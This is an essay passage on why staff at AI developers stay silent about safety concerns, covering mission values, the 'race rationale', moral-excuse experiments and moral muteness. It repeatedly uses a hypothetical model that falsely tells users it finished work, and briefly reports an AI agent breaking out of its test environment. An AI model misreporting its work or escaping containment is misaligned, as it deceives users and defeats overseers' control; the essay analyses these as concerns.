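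Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, time and comfort for it, and they held their zoo to a higher standard. Managers therefore have some power over employees with a calling, who will put up with conditions that others would reject. But these employees also have a reason to judge managers severely when the animals' care falls short.

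A high standard gives people a reason to object, but Bunderson and Thompson's results do not show that keepers with a calling objected more often. Someone who would give up a great deal to stay also cannot credibly threaten to leave. *Understanding Job Satisfaction and Occupational Stressors of Distinctive Roles*, a later paper based on a survey of 311 zoo and aquarium professionals, lists dissatisfaction with upper management and a lack of opportunities to make positive changes among the risks of such work. People in that position may care a lot about how their employer behaves and still see no point in speaking up. BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* quotes Thompson saying that a calling can "complicate things" at any organization with strong values.

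### When stated values turn staff against their leaders

High standards can also produce resentment that leaders never hear about. In *When Company Values Backfire*, Edmondson and Cha (2002) studied a small advertising agency they called Maverick, whose chief executive promoted strong values. These values included openness, diversity and a sense of community, according to the blog Adam Smith, Esq. (2006). When the chief executive decided to expand the company, employees thought he was being greedy.

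CFO magazine reported that some employees took the talk of teamwork and camaraderie as a rejection of all rank, which was more than management had intended. When four long-serving employees became shareholders, a colleague complained that everyone was supposed to be on the same level. Management replied that the company had never worked that way. Employees were unlikely to take such complaints to top management, which therefore did not know how angry they were.

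In 2006 the two researchers described a "hypocrisy attribution dynamic", in which strong values lead employees to interpret leaders' actions in moral terms, see some decisions as hypocritical, and become disenchanted. Employees of an ordinary company might be disappointed when it expands, but the company has not made them a promise that expanding could seem to break. An engineer at an AI developer might understand "for the benefit of humanity" as a promise that launch dates will never affect safety decisions. If she then hears her manager mention a competitor's launch, she may conclude that the mission was never sincere and stop raising concerns.

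Edmondson and Cha advise leaders to explain in concrete terms what their values mean, to anticipate which decisions will look inconsistent, and to make clear that criticism will not be punished. This advice is sensible if employees have misunderstood their leader. But sometimes employees are right that a leader is a hypocrite, and a better explanation would not fix that. The study also covered only one small agency, so it shows how values can lead to silence but not how often they do.

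### When a mission helps and when it hinders

The evidence suggests that a mission encourages dissent when employees can see that a particular decision conflicts with it. It is more likely to suppress dissent when leaders have persuaded them that the decision serves the mission, as Milgram's volunteers accepted that the shocks served science. A specific commitment, such as not releasing a model while a false report about its own work remains unexplained, should therefore help the engineer more than a promise to benefit humanity. She could point to the commitment and ask whether the release meets it. With only the general promise to cite, she could be told by her manager that releasing the model benefits humanity too.

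Employees who recognize a conflict may still stay silent. The Swiss doctors and nurses who felt a duty to their patients also considered the consequences for themselves, and Maverick's employees kept their grievances from the people who could have responded. A committed employee who thinks nobody will listen may give up or leave. Leaders who want the benefits of a mission therefore have to show that objections can change decisions, which fits Sherf and colleagues' finding that voice depends heavily on perceived impact.

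None of these groups closely resembles highly paid AI researchers. The Italian students received €4 and would probably never see the experimenter again. A manager who influences an engineer's career has much more power than that experimenter, which might make refusal rarer. But the engineer also has expert knowledge, weeks to think and perhaps offers from other labs. The 21 percent who refused when alone therefore can't tell us how many AI researchers would object, though it seems plausible that allies in the room would help them object too.

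Zookeepers differ from AI researchers most obviously in pay. A keeper gives up money by staying in the job, which is fairly good evidence that she cares about the animals. An AI researcher may lose a fortune if she leaves, so her belief in the mission and her financial interest both give her reason to stay and keep on good terms with her colleagues. She may find it hard to know which of them is keeping her quiet. Federal employees are a better comparison because they were reporting real problems at work, but they had legal protections that many AI researchers lack and were mostly reporting waste that had already happened.

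Better evidence would come from inside AI developers. Researchers could ask staff how committed they are to the mission, record the concerns they raise over the following year, and compare people with similar pay and unvested shares. They would also need to ask staff privately about concerns they kept to themselves.

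## "If we slow down, worse actors win": the argument and experiments on similar excuses

Without knowing the engineer's test results, her manager can agree that another week would make this model safer, then argue that a less careful company will use the week to get ahead. Anyone who accepts this argument, the race rationale, can see a delay as a threat to the mission.

### The premises

The argument is usually made in fragments. Put together, it has five premises:

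1. Many organizations can build powerful AI, so one company's restraint will not stop it.
2. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how carefully its makers build it.
3. Our company is more careful than the one that would take its place.
4. The company in the lead has the most influence over how the others behave.
5. If we slow down alone, we lose the lead and gain too little safety to make up for it.

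If all five are true, slowing down alone makes the world less safe.

Anthropic's chief executive comes close to stating the first four premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when many actors can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously." He thinks a careful company can lower the total risk compared with a world without it, and that its example has more force if it leads. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had warned that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. OpenAI is a better source for the fifth premise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports OpenAI's argument that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind.

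Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. He has also changed his mind about part of the fifth premise. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the simple ones of the time. But he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on safety. He still considers stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

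### What the argument does to an objection

A manager can use the race rationale to answer an objection before anyone makes it. If he opens the release meeting by reminding everyone what a competitor is about to launch, an engineer already knows how he will answer a request for another week. After enough meetings, she can predict his answer without the reminder. If the argument persuades her, she has no objection left to withhold, like the group members in four of the six decisions that Clark McCauley re-examined. If it only half persuades her, she may stay silent because she has no reply ready.

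The argument also makes an objector seem to be helping a rival. Her colleagues might ordinarily find a request for more testing tiresome, but they may find it disloyal if they believe that every lost week benefits a reckless company or a hostile government. Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. In the earlier calculation, the engineer speaks if q × V is greater than c. The race rationale lowers V, because a delay seems less valuable, and raises c, because objecting seems disloyal.

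The engineer also cannot check most of her manager's reply. She knows her odd runs better than anyone in the room, but the reply is about competitors' plans, which she sees only from outside. She would have to prove that a week's delay would not hurt the company's position, which is as hard as proving that the model is dangerous.

### A worked case

Some invented numbers show how much depends on facts that staff could dispute. Suppose a careful lab and a less careful rival are competing, and each has a 50 percent chance of leading when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful lab leads and 8 percent if the rival does. The total risk is

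0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 8% = 6.5%

The careful lab now considers a pause that would cut its chance of leading to 30 percent.

| What happens | Careful lab's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if the rival leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 50% | 5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| The careful lab pauses but becomes no safer | 30% | 5% | 8% | 7.1% |
| The careful lab pauses and becomes safer | 30% | 3% | 8% | 6.5% |
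| The same pause, and the rival slows down too | 30% | 3% | 6% | 5.1% |

The race rationale is right in the second row, where the pause makes everyone less safe. The pause makes no difference to the total in the third row and clearly helps in the fourth.

The total equals the rival's risk minus the product of the careful lab's chance of leading and the gap between the two risks. Without a pause, this is 8 − 0.5 × 3, or 6.5. Being ahead is therefore valuable only in proportion to how much safer the careful lab actually is. Executives may know more than the engineer about the chance of leading, but she and the rest of the safety staff know at least as much about the gap.

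Suppose her odd runs suggest that the risk from her own lab is 7 percent, not 5. The total risk without a pause is then 7.5 percent. A pause that cuts her lab's risk to 3 percent lowers the total to 6.5 percent, even though it makes the lab less likely to lead. If her lab is no safer than its rival, losing the lead does not increase the risk.

The length of the delay also matters, so someone who is right that a long pause would be a mistake can easily be wrong about a week's delay. The pause in the table lowers the lab's chance of leading by 20 percentage points, but the engineer wants only a week. If a week lowers that chance by one point, the delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces her lab's risk from 5 percent to below about 4.94 percent.

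The first row is also uncertain because rivals respond to what the careful lab does. If the careful lab were out of the race, the rival would certainly lead, and if its risk stayed at 8 percent, the total risk would be higher than 6.5 percent. But the rival might be hurrying partly because the careful lab is close behind. If the rival would take more care without that pressure and reduce its risk to 6 percent, the world would have been safer had the careful lab never entered. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, which makes this a real possibility, though he judges that the benefits have outweighed it.

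These figures leave out the benefits of AI and the differences between kinds of catastrophe, and nobody can measure the percentages. But an executive who says that slowing down would make things worse has made some estimate of them, and staff can ask what it is.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Economists have tested a related excuse, that someone else will do the harm if you don't. In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a mouse die. About 46 percent accepted when they decided alone, and about 76 percent did in a market where several buyers and sellers bargained. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. One possible reason is that anyone who turns down a deal can expect another trader to make it.

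Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later replicated the main result but rejected the conclusion. People in the market had decided repeatedly, while those deciding alone had done so only once. When both groups decided repeatedly, the difference disappeared, so the experiment is poor evidence about markets or the excuse.

A later experiment isolated the excuse much better. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) compared people who each decided alone whether to kill one mouse with people who decided in groups of eight. Everyone in a group chose at the same time, and anyone who chose to kill received €10. If one person did so, all eight mice died. Falk and Szech (2017) reported in a working paper with the same title that all the mice died in every group. They found that 46.0 percent of the 124 people who decided alone chose to kill, compared with 58.6 percent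 of the 128 people in groups.

Participants chose to kill mice for money more often when they thought their own choice would make no difference. Of the 17 who expected nobody else in their group to kill, only one did. Among those who were certain their choice could not save the mice, about 18 percent still refused the money. Participants said what they expected of others only after choosing, so some may have been justifying themselves, but 87 uninvolved people who predicted the results of a similar experiment gave similar estimates.

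In a similar experiment, each person could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Some people decided alone and others in groups of eight, where if anyone kept the money, the charity got nothing from that group. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups that chose simultaneously, 58.3 percent did, and no group made a donation. In groups whose members chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done, 72.1 percent kept it. The first person to choose behaved much like someone deciding alone, but once anyone had kept the money, hardly anyone after them chose to give. After learning the result of the first round, the groups were more selfish in the second, while people deciding alone hardly changed.

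For these participants the excuse was usually true. If people in groups had behaved as people did alone, the chance that all seven others would spare the mice would have been 0.54^7, or about 1 percent. Someone who took the €10 could correctly say that refusing would almost certainly have saved no mice. Each person's reasoning was nearly sound, but together they produced a worse result that they could have avoided. No mice survived when people decided in groups, compared with just over half when people decided alone.

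Simply reading an excuse can make people act more selfishly. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) had about 2,400 Germans make three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Some of the choices had real consequences, either money for the participant or a donation to a climate charity. One group also read that if they didn't take the flight, "someone else might take it instead", with similar statements for the other products. According to the preliminary results, this group made more selfish choices, particularly about travel and clothing. They also thought selfish choices were more common and more acceptable, and they needed less money to make one. A company that keeps repeating the race rationale might change what its staff regard as normal in the same way, even if nothing about its rivals changes.

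A clear rule about what is wrong may limit the excuse, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir concluded that people did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, and used it more when no such norm existed. In the 2023 version, they wrote only that their data were consistent with a norm limiting the excuse. Danzer and Holzmann cite a 2024 market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues that found the opposite. Its participants agreed that the excuse was unacceptable but acted on it anyway. A company rule against releasing a model with an unexplained false report might help the engineer, but probably only if people expect managers to enforce it.

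In all these experiments, people gained a little money by causing harm. The engineer gains nothing immediately from silence, though her shares give her a reason to want the release. A more important difference is that participants could say only that refusing would change nothing. Someone using the race rationale can also say that refusing would make the outcome *worse*, because a more reckless person would take over. None of these experiments tested that stronger claim, which might well have more influence on people who care about the outcome.

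### When the excuse is a good argument

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the weaker claim in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples was a scientist who works on chemical weapons because somebody else would take the job if he refused. Glover accepted that this reasoning may be sound if only outcomes matter and refusing would change nothing. But he thought people often call a difference zero when it is small.

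Glover imagined a hundred villagers, each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive and each steals one bowl, plainly leaving someone hungry. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but they all go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm even though nobody can perceive that share. In the same way, one company's decision to skip a week of testing might add very little to the speed of the whole industry, but that speed is the combined result of such decisions. Glover also pointed to side effects, such as how one person's refusal or cooperation influences other people.

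In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams published a case closer to the race rationale. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory offers him a job developing them, and if he declines, the laboratory will hire someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams complained that under a morality based only on outcomes, George should take the job, and how deeply the work conflicts with his beliefs would count for little.

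Suppose George accepts. He makes the world safer only if he behaves differently from the enthusiast, by working more slowly or objecting to the worst projects. If he works just as fast because another laboratory is also working fast, his reason for taking the job no longer holds. The same is true of an AI developer that considers itself the careful one. It is careful partly because staff report odd results and managers act on them. If the company uses the race to justify silencing these people, it becomes less careful, and the third premise, on which the rest of the argument depends, becomes less true.

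The same words can therefore be a sound argument or a convenient excuse, depending mostly on how people use them. Someone making an argument should be able to name a fact that would change her mind, and should have tried to find out whether it is true. Amodei names one when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But that condition is hard to meet, and it would not help the engineer, who doubts one release rather than the whole project.

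### The defense and its critics

The best defense of the race rationale is that it is sometimes true, and that people who ignore it can do harm despite good intentions. The engineer may be right about her model but misjudge the effects of a delay if waiting a week really would give control of the technology to someone worse. Refusing to consider that possibility would protect her own sense of integrity while putting other people at risk.

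Amodei adds that a careful company can also make its rivals safer. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other developers can adopt. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. In the worked case, if this influence reduced the rival's risk from 8 percent to 7, the total would fall from 6.5 percent to 6, with no change in who leads. However, the evidence for this influence is Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in believing it.

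That interest is one of the critics' main complaints. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about a race driven by commercial incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to go public. He also rejected the idea that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can change what is profitable. This challenges the first premise. If governments can restrain every developer, "someone else will build it" is a prediction about policy, and companies that lobby governments help determine whether it comes true.

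Other critics object to describing AI development as a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that this description could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, since it could encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) challenges the claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the worked case, a company that announces a race may frighten its rival into taking more risks, and can then point to the rival's recklessness as a reason to hurry. However, companies do compete for customers and investors, and they would still do so if everybody stopped using the word "race".

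Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps how high the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But he and other leaders mostly conclude that everyone should slow down together.

### Slowing down together

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were treating a slowdown as a coordination problem, in which each company would prefer that all of them slow down but fears doing so alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July staff statement, describes the same pressure on companies and countries. The table above has this structure, with 5.1 percent if both labs slow down and possibly 7.1 percent if only the careful one does. The problem is worse if each lab thinks it is the careful one, even though at most one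 can be right, because both will then fear slowing down alone.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

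They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki had proposed this measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that the scores would help competitors but arguing that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

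Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the equivalent figures for Anthropic and offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. By Lorica's account, Anthropic fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training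 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a simple version of the limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game it.

These disagreements are about how to measure progress. The two companies largely agree on the need for restraint, which weakens the race rationale as a reply to dissent. If every developer had to stop at the same limit, nobody could say that an objector was helping a rival. But an agreement is still some way off. Amodei expects that some forms of coordination between companies will need government support because of legal obstacles, and that it will be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments comply.

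Until there is an agreement, a manager can tell the engineer that he agrees with her, that the company has publicly called for a slower pace, and that it will slow down as soon as the others do. She still wouldn't get the extra week. But she could answer that OpenAI has already slowed down without waiting for anyone. When an AI agent broke out of its test environment in September, OpenAI suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", according to a statement Constantin quotes. So a developer can slow down alone when it thinks the reason is good enough. The engineer could accept that a long pause would be a mistake and still ask her manager how much of its lead he expects their company to lose by waiting one week.

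## How moral language drops out of workplace decisions

When an engineer asks how much of its lead the company would lose by delaying a release, the meeting turns to schedules and competitors. Perhaps nobody asks whether it is acceptable to give people a model that sometimes misreports its own work. This omission can have two causes that look the same from outside. In moral muteness, people hold moral views about a decision but don't express them in moral terms. In ethical fading, they stop seeing the moral side of the decision, so they have no moral view to express. Protecting people who speak up might help an engineer who is troubled but morally mute, but one whose concern has faded first needs something to make her notice the problem again.

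### Seeing the issue but not naming it

Bird and Waters (1989), in *The Moral Muteness of Managers*, described how many managers were reluctant to discuss moral issues in ethical terms, even when they were acting for moral reasons. Managers saw moral talk as a threat to harmony, to their effectiveness and to their image as powerful people. Someone who called a practice wrong might seem disruptive, inefficient or idealistic. Bird and Waters thought this reluctance did long-term harm, including stress for individual managers and neglect of real abuses. They also warned that it could lead to "moral amnesia", a condition similar to ethical fading in which people forget that business practices have an ethical side.

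Waters and Bird reported in an earlier paper from the same research, *The Moral Dimension of Organizational Culture* (1987), that the managers they interviewed had similar moral standards but seldom discussed them with colleagues. Morality was a live topic for individuals but "close to a non-topic among groups of managers." Almost half the cases the managers described involved behavior they considered immoral, ambiguous or uncertain. This share does not show how common such behavior is, because the researchers had asked about moral issues and thought their method encouraged managers to dwell on cases where they had behaved well.

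Some managers turned a moral question into a technical one. One said his company sold products with more toxic material than some US jurisdictions considered safe, and added that "we don't think the standards are realistic." He may have been right about the standards, but he had stopped discussing whether the products might harm customers.

*Moral Muteness* (Bird, 2025) also counts people as morally mute when they whisper their concerns, bury them in long reports or present them as matters of cost or strategy. Bird describes engineers who quietly warned their superiors that a new brake for US Air Force planes was too weak. After company test flights confirmed this, the engineers altered their report to allow for longer stopping distances and submitted it unsigned. The brake failed the Air Force's tests, and the company had to redesign it at much greater expense.

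Bird thinks many people don't speak up because they see only two choices, heroism and silence, and overlook smaller steps such as asking a question, proposing a trial or finding an ally. Companies can make this worse by setting up channels that suit only accusations. An anonymous hotline is useful to someone who has seen a colleague take a bribe, but less so to an engineer who wants to talk through results she can't explain.

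Moral muteness also varies by country. For *The Moral Muteness of Managers: An Anglo-American Phenomenon?*, Molthan-Hill interviewed 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy between 2002 and 2004. The British managers stressed that they were morally neutral, while the German managers tended to use moral arguments about the environment and often gave them more weight than financial ones. The sample is small, and people may talk differently to a researcher than in a meeting, but the contrast suggests that business does not require moral muteness.

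Workplace culture may matter too. Minette Drumwright and Patrick Murphy interviewed more than 50 advertising professionals at 29 agencies, according to McCombs School of Business' *Business Ethics Is Not an Oxymoron*. They distinguished moral muteness from "moral myopia", a failure to see moral issues clearly. University of Notre Dame's *study finds moral myopia and muteness in marketing* reports that nearly everyone who took ethics seriously worked at an agency that seemed to encourage noticing and discussing it. Those agencies may have made their staff more thoughtful, or may have attracted people who already were.

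### The price of translating a concern

Employees have a good practical reason to avoid moral language, because business language may work better. Crane (2000), in *Corporate greening as amoralization*, studied employees who championed environmental policies inside companies, a form of issue selling. In conventional companies, people preferred to talk about science, costs and customers, and regarded moral language as emotive. Crane called the result "amoralization", because the environment stopped being a moral subject at work even as companies did more about it.

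The engineer might do the same, telling the meeting that false reports will annoy customers when her real worry is that someone will rely on one and get hurt. Her argument may win her the extra week. But if the sales team shows that customers hardly notice the false reports, she has lost her only argument, even though nobody has addressed her real worry. Her colleagues also still don't know what she thinks is wrong.

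### Ceasing to see the issue

The best-known experiments on how a moral question disappears involve fines. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of situations in which people could gain by not cooperating. In one setup, described in Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's *Stumbling into Bad Behavior*, participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced none.

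The second of the three studies suggested that this happened because fines led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. The third supported the idea that how people see the decision affects whether they consider the size of the penalty at all.

A weak fine can backfire. Suppose a team will earn $50,000 in bonuses for releasing a model on time, and breaking a safety rule carries a $100,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of being caught. The expected fine is only $10,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. Without the fine, the team could not have made this calculation and might simply have asked whether it ought to follow the rule. A fine large enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable would avoid the problem, but only while people expected the company to enforce it.

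*How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) tested penalties that include an admission of fault. Its 480 online participants each received one of two scenarios. In one, adapted from the 1999 research, they managed a plant and decided how much to run its expensive pollution controls. When the penalty fell on managers personally, those who would also have to admit fault were more likely to see the choice as an ethical one, and complied more, than those who would only pay. All the main versions included a penalty, so Sooy did not test whether a weak penalty is worse than none.

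Sooy also found that when the admission of fault would stay private, more participants still saw an ethical choice, but they did not comply more, so noticing a moral issue is not enough to make people act on it. Participants who expected financial costs complied more often but were less likely to do more than the minimum, whereas those who expected social costs tended to comply more fully. An AI developer that fines teams for missing a required safety test might therefore find that they run the test but do little beyond it.

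### Euphemism, small steps and self-deception

In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Tenbrunsel and Messick proposed a broader account. People can act in their own interest while believing that they have kept to their principles, because the ethical side of the choice fades from view. They named four things that make this self-deception easier:

- Euphemisms, which describe an act without its unpleasant parts.
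- A slippery slope, on which each step looks much like the last one.
- Mistakes about what caused a harm. The engineer may not think of her silence as one of the causes.
- The difficulty of seeing a situation from anyone's position but one's own.

They argued that ethics training has limited effects because it ignores these influences. An engineer who can pass a test on ethical principles may still not notice that those principles apply in her release meeting.

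The slippery slope resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, except that Vaughan's account does not require self-deception. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) report six experiments in which repeated dishonest acts could lead to continuous dishonesty. Drawing people's attention to their own selfish actions made this less likely. Other laboratories should confirm the result, because an influential paper on honesty that Ariely co-authored was retracted in 2021 for fabricated data. He denies fabricating the data.

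Timing may also matter. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, argue that people think about their values when they predict what they will do and when they look back on it, but mostly about practical matters while they are doing it. An engineer who expects on Monday to object to a release might spend Thursday's meeting thinking only about what is practical. They cite an experiment by Mary Kern and Dolly Chugh in which negotiators who stood to lose something lied more than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure. A release meeting dominated by a competitor's launch date would combine a potential loss with time pressure.

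Their most vivid example is harder to classify. A trader recalled knowing that the returns on Bernard Madoff's fund, which turned out to be a fraud, were statistically impossible, but he said "you'd stop yourself from wondering." Rees and colleagues treat this as fading, but the trader had noticed the problem and chosen not to think about it. That puts him somewhere between a person who can't see an issue and one who won't mention it.

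### Euphemistic labelling

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people do harm without condemning themselves for it. One way is euphemistic labelling, which means giving a harmful act a harmless name. In a 1975 laboratory study by Edward Diener and colleagues, people behaved much more aggressively when assaulting someone had a sanitized label.

People can also morally disengage by using strongly moral language. Bandura's *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) lists redefining harmful conduct as honorable and comparing it with something worse. People can use the race rationale to do both. But anyone who calls this "disengagement" assumes that the release is wrong, which is usually what is in dispute.

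### How well the evidence holds up

The evidence that wording affects behavior is stronger than the evidence that it makes people lose sight of moral concerns. Rees and colleagues cite studies in which people were less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in one with identical payoffs called a "community" game. But the players may have expected others to be selfish and still seen any moral issue. Rees and colleagues also offer fading as a possible explanation of earlier findings about incentives, losses and power, but a negotiator who lies for $100, for example, may be fully aware that she is doing something wrong.

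Some related findings have failed to replicate. In 2025, Li and colleagues failed to reproduce a result by Gino, Shu and Bazerman about how seemingly irrelevant factors affect judgments of unethical behavior, according to *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications. Another team ran three studies and found no sign that people remember their own imagined wrongdoing less accurately. Both failures are reasons to be cautious about ethical fading, a theory from the same field, though neither refutes it.

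Fading is also hard to measure. Asking the engineer whether she saw an ethical issue may make her see one, and if she says it was purely a business decision, she may be making an excuse.

### What AI developers' phrases leave out

The table compares some phrases that AI developers have used with plainer descriptions of the same acts.

| Phrase | Plainer description |
|---|---|
| "Benefits all of humanity" (OpenAI's charter) | We are building something that will affect everyone, including people who had no say in it. |
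| "Iterative deployment" (OpenAI's release strategy) | We release a model before we know all its effects, watch what happens and fix what we can. |
| "High capability" in biology (OpenAI's safety framework and launch documents) | This model might help a beginner cause severe biological harm, so we are adding protections. |
| "Not fully negligible" (Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report) | There is a small chance that our model will contribute to a catastrophe. |
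| Signals that "could have triggered an earlier response" (OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach) | We had warnings and let the test continue. |

The original phrases tend to omit people. "Iterative deployment" leaves out the users who bear some of the risk while the company learns, which may be why David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, called it trial and error. The phrase in the last row says that signals fail to trigger a response, but doesn't mention anyone making a decision.

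But a critic who chooses both the phrases and their translations can make any company look evasive. The plain translations also omit things such as the good a model might do and how well the protections work. Technical terms save time and can be more exact than ordinary words. These companies are also often blunt. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

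A label's definition usually gives its plain meaning, but people in a meeting may use the label and forget the definition. The engineer's finding might appear on a slide as "task-status misreporting, low frequency, mitigation in progress". Her colleagues would find it harder to skip if she instead wrote, "The model sometimes tells people it has finished work that it hasn't. We don't know why, and someone may rely on it."

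### Has the question gone, or does it seem answered?

Moral questions could drop out of decisions at an AI developer for two nearly opposite reasons. Product language might remove them, as the fines did in 1999, so that staff discuss error rates and launch dates but not harm. Or constant talk of the mission might make the questions seem already answered. If the company exists to make AI safe, its staff may assume that someone has already thought through the ethics of anything it releases.

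Bird's work offers some support for the second explanation. He observed that when people use moral talk mostly to praise themselves and blame others, ethics comes to seem a matter of saints and sinners, and colleagues become less willing to discuss everyday problems. Research on moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel freer to do a bad one, offers only weak support. Blanken and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. When Kuper and Bott corrected for unpublished results in 2019, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero.

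Both explanations could be true at different levels of one company. Crane studied some "social mission companies", which put social goals ahead of economic ones. Their senior managers talked intensively about their own moral values but were reluctant to use that language with other levels of the organization. An AI developer might similarly have executives who write about humanity in moral terms while its engineers describe problems in technical terms.

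Release documents alone could not show whether staff saw a moral issue, because people who leave moral words out of a memo might see no such issue or might be hiding their concern behind business terms. Researchers would need to interview the same people privately and ask what kind of decision it was before mentioning ethics. They could also run an experiment in which staff read an invented release memo and list their objections. Some would read a version written only in product terms, and others would read the same memo with a paragraph about the mission added.

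| | Product language removes the question | Mission language seems to answer it | Staff see the question but stay mute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral words in release documents** | Rare | Common, but only in general statements of purpose | Rare |
| **Private description of the decision** | "It was a product decision" | "It was a moral decision, and our mission settles it" | "It was a moral decision, and it bothered me" |
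| **Effect of adding the mission paragraph** | More objections | Fewer objections, or no change | More objections only if staff take it as permission to raise moral concerns |

A third version of the memo could describe plainly who might get hurt and how. If that version drew more objections than the one with the mission paragraph, companies would have an easy way to encourage dissent.

### People who talk about extinction

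The most obvious difficulty with applying either concept is that people at these companies often talk about morality. Amodei publishes long essays about the dangers of what his company builds, and Altman and Brockman have called for limits on superintelligence. Leaders who had lost sight of the moral stakes would not discuss them so often. More than a thousand employees also signed the July staff letter, which morally mute people would not have done.

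One reply is that this talk concerns the future of humanity, and people can discuss that passionately while treating a particular release as a scheduling issue. Bird considered muteness a matter of degree, so someone could be outspoken about the industry and mute about a colleague's safety test. The reply is reasonable, but it could easily become unfalsifiable. If silence counts as evidence of muteness, and moral talk counts as evidence that the mission has settled the question, then nothing these companies' staff say or don't say could count against the theory.

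The best evidence against this explanation would come from the record of an actual release decision. Suppose the minutes of the engineer's meeting showed that her colleagues named the people a false report might hurt, argued about whether the risk to them was acceptable, and voted to release the model anyway. Neither muteness nor fading would explain that decision. A critic would have to argue that her colleagues had weighed the risk badly.

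## How safety teams compete for attention and compute

Senior managers have many things to discuss at a release meeting, and they can weigh the engineer's odd runs only if those runs are on the agenda. Safety teams compete with product teams for the managers' attention and for compute, the time on specialized chips that AI companies need to train, test and run their models. Compute used to investigate a strange result can't be used to train the next model or serve customers.

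### How employees sell an issue

The management researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the idea of issue selling in a 1993 paper. They argued that an issue becomes important to an organization only when people persuade senior managers, who can't attend to everything, to spend time on it. A seller first decides whether to raise the issue, since a failed attempt may damage credibility she will need later. She then decides how to frame it, whether to attach it to something managers already care about, and whom to involve. She can use a formal channel, such as a written report, or an informal one, such as a chat after lunch.

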